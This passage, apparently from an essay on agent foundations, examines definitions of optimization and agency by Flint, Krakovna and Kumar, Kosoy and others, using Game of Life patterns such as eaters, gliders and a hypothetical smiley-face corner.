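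The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about c, which can fail. There may be no context that can rotate a glider gun neatly, even though a person can do so with an editing program. Some changes, such as the toggle in Salo and Törmä's köynnös, cannot be caused by anything on the grid. A designer could also put the input tape behind a wall that stops gliders, if anyone manages to build such a wall.

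Alternatively, the machine could accept a new input only after receiving a password, such as a particular sequence of gliders and gaps in 20 time slots. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences would unlock it, but because of that one, the machine would fail a definition that requires success in every context. If we instead measured robustness by the share of sequences that don't change the target, the machine would score above 99.9999%. Retargetability may therefore reduce robustness very little, depending on how we measure it.

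We could also let the target depend on the context, so that changing the input counts as giving an instruction. In the comments on Flint's essay, Shah defined a task as an environment together with a target, and said that an object solves the task if adding it turns the environment into an optimizing system for that target. An object has more general intelligence if it can solve more tasks and more varied ones. Flint noted that the object needs some information about the goal. If someone writes the goal into a robot's memory, then strictly speaking the object is different for each task, just as each pᵢ is a different pattern. Shah had imagined that the task would specify the goal. On a Life grid, that specification would be part of the context and the machine would have to read it, so someone would have to decide which gliders are instructions and which are interference.

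### Succeeding without knowing the world in advance

In her review of Flint's essay, Kosoy sums up her requirement that an agent succeed in a whole class of universes as "agency = optimization + learning". She finds this idea throughout the theory of reinforcement learning and in existing definitions of intelligence. She argues that without this requirement, the study of dangerous optimizers would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, since bacteria and a warming climate also move towards certain states. She adds that these dangers need very different solutions.

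Krakovna and Kumar's definition already includes part of this. The pattern p is the same in every context, so nobody can adjust it to suit the one it gets. But a pattern can succeed in a great many contexts without learning anything. In this drawing, the pattern consists of a glider and an eater 1 (O), and the context may or may not contain a block (B):

```
.O............
..O...........
OOO...........
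..............
..............
.....BB.......
.....BB.......
..............
..............
..............
..........OO..
..........O.O.
............O.
............OO
```

Only the eater is left at the end, whether or not the block is there. If the block is there, the glider hits it and both disappear within ten generations. Otherwise, the glider flies on and the eater absorbs it by generation 30.

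Twenty of these units, placed far apart on the same grid, form a larger pattern. Each of the 20 places may or may not contain a block, which gives 1,048,576 contexts, all of which end with the same 20 eaters. Without the pattern, the blocks would stay where they were and each context would have a different final state. So the pattern has a large basin, a target with one member and a clear effect on the outcome. It also does not have to be set up for a particular context. But this is because its builder prepared for every case. The pattern never uses any information about where the blocks are, and a block off the gliders' paths would stay there forever.

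Kosoy's formula excludes this pattern only because it includes learning as well as success. To apply it in Life, we would have to define learning in terms of cells. We could require that the pattern store information about its surroundings and later act differently because of it. It wouldn't be enough for the context to change the pattern's state, because a glider changes the state of an eater too. The machine that tests whether an area is clear before building there would meet the stricter requirement, at least in a small way.

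Kosoy's criterion is less simple than Flint's. The ball in the valley and the tree would still be optimizing systems, but they wouldn't be agents unless they learned. Wentworth thought trees might be closer to agents than Flint allowed, since they grow towards light and water and seem to predict the seasons. Whether a tree learns in Kosoy's sense depends on how much of this behavior its genes fix in advance.

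### Judging a pattern by its computation

Ngo's first attempt to define optimization in terms of computation requires an optimizer to plan towards a goal. This would exclude eaters, Toom's rule and the pattern with 20 gliders, because they respond in a fixed way and consider no alternatives.

Ngo's view would also count a planner that fails as an optimizer. Suppose someone builds a computer in Life that works out how to clear a region, but a stray glider destroys it before it can start. Under Krakovna and Kumar's definition, the computer fails in that context in the same way as a block that a glider destroys. On Ngo's view, it was an optimizer until the glider hit it. Shah had criticized Flint's framework for leaving out motivation and trying, and Flint agreed that it is very difficult to say much about intentions from the outside.

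A drawback of this definition is that outcomes no longer determine whether something is an optimizer. A computer sealed off in a corner of the grid could qualify by making excellent plans, even if it never affected a cell outside itself. A machine that looks up the right response in an enormous table might not qualify, even if it reached the target as reliably as the planner. The definition would presumably also exclude Flint's tree, along with evolution.

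We also have to identify the computation. A glider can stand for a 1 in one machine and a 0 in another, and Life's rule doesn't specify which cells hold a goal or a plan. If we can choose any interpretation of the cells after watching a run, we can read a plan into almost anything. An acceptable interpretation would have to be simple and work for many inputs, so we would again need to compare histories.

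It may be possible to combine the two approaches by using outcomes to find candidates and then looking inside them. Altair proposes a version of this, which is to search for a stored criterion, sensors, and mechanisms that act on what the sensors detect. This test is weaker than requiring planning, so a thermostat might pass, but people can at least look for those parts in a pattern of cells.

### The theorems that Krakovna and Kumar asked for

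Examining a pattern's internal workings would matter less if we could prove that only certain kinds of pattern can be robust. Krakovna and Kumar asked whether, for some class of contexts, a robust pattern must be "agent-like" in some way, for example by doing something like perception. They also asked for "no-free-lunch" theorems, which would identify combinations of C and P for which no pattern is robust.

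The pattern with 20 gliders shows that a pattern can be robust across a million contexts without perceiving anything, and the same is true for infinitely many. A lone glider aimed at a block on the lane in the drawing destroys the block at any distance, so the glider is robust for the empty grid within an infinite set of contexts. A theorem about perception would therefore need contexts that vary in a way no fixed response can handle.

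Flint has proposed settings that might qualify. In one, a designer chooses the starting state of one corner of a grid. The grid is 10³⁰ cells on each side, and the corner is 10²⁰ cells on each side. The rest of the grid starts at random, and the designer doesn't see it. Flint asks whether the corner can make the whole grid eventually look like a giant smiley face. Flint hypothesizes that any pattern with this sort of control over a much larger region must get it through perception, cognition and action, in a form we would recognize as AI.

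Itaibn, who had run the glider experiments, doubted this. Itaibn argued that a random start settles into debris that is statistically much the same everywhere, so if the debris can be cleared, one strategy should work across the whole grid. Finding that strategy might take great intelligence, but the designer could then build it into the corner, so the pattern itself wouldn't need anything like an AI. Another reader objected that the designer knows both the rule and the distribution of the random cells, and said a real test of intelligence would require the pattern to discover such things for itself. Flint replied to itaibn that matter is also spread fairly evenly through our own universe, yet rearranging it on a large scale seems to require something like an AI. This analogy doesn't prove the hypothesis, which remains a conjecture.

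Negative results are easier to prove. Richard Kennaway, another reader, pointed out that the random part of Flint's grid could be empty except for a copy of the designer's corner, rotated by half a turn, in the opposite corner. Life's rule treats all directions alike, so a grid that starts with this symmetry keeps it forever and can never show a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Flint therefore required success for only 99% of the possible random fills.

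The same argument limits the mobile eater. Suppose two mobile eaters meet, placed so that the whole grid looks the same after half a turn. If one consumed the other and moved away, the grid would have to keep this symmetry with only one mobile eater on it. But a pattern with this symmetry can't travel, because its centre of symmetry never moves. So no mobile eater can end up alone on the grid in every finite context.

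Speed also limits a mobile eater. Cunningham notes that patterns in Life can spread into empty space by at most one cell every two generations, counting a diagonal step as two cells. Gliders already move at this speed, so nothing can catch one from behind. If a context contains a glider flying away from the mobile eater, with some empty space between them, the glider will escape and the eater will never be alone. Any set of contexts in which a mobile eater always succeeds must leave out such gliders, unless something else on the grid stops them.
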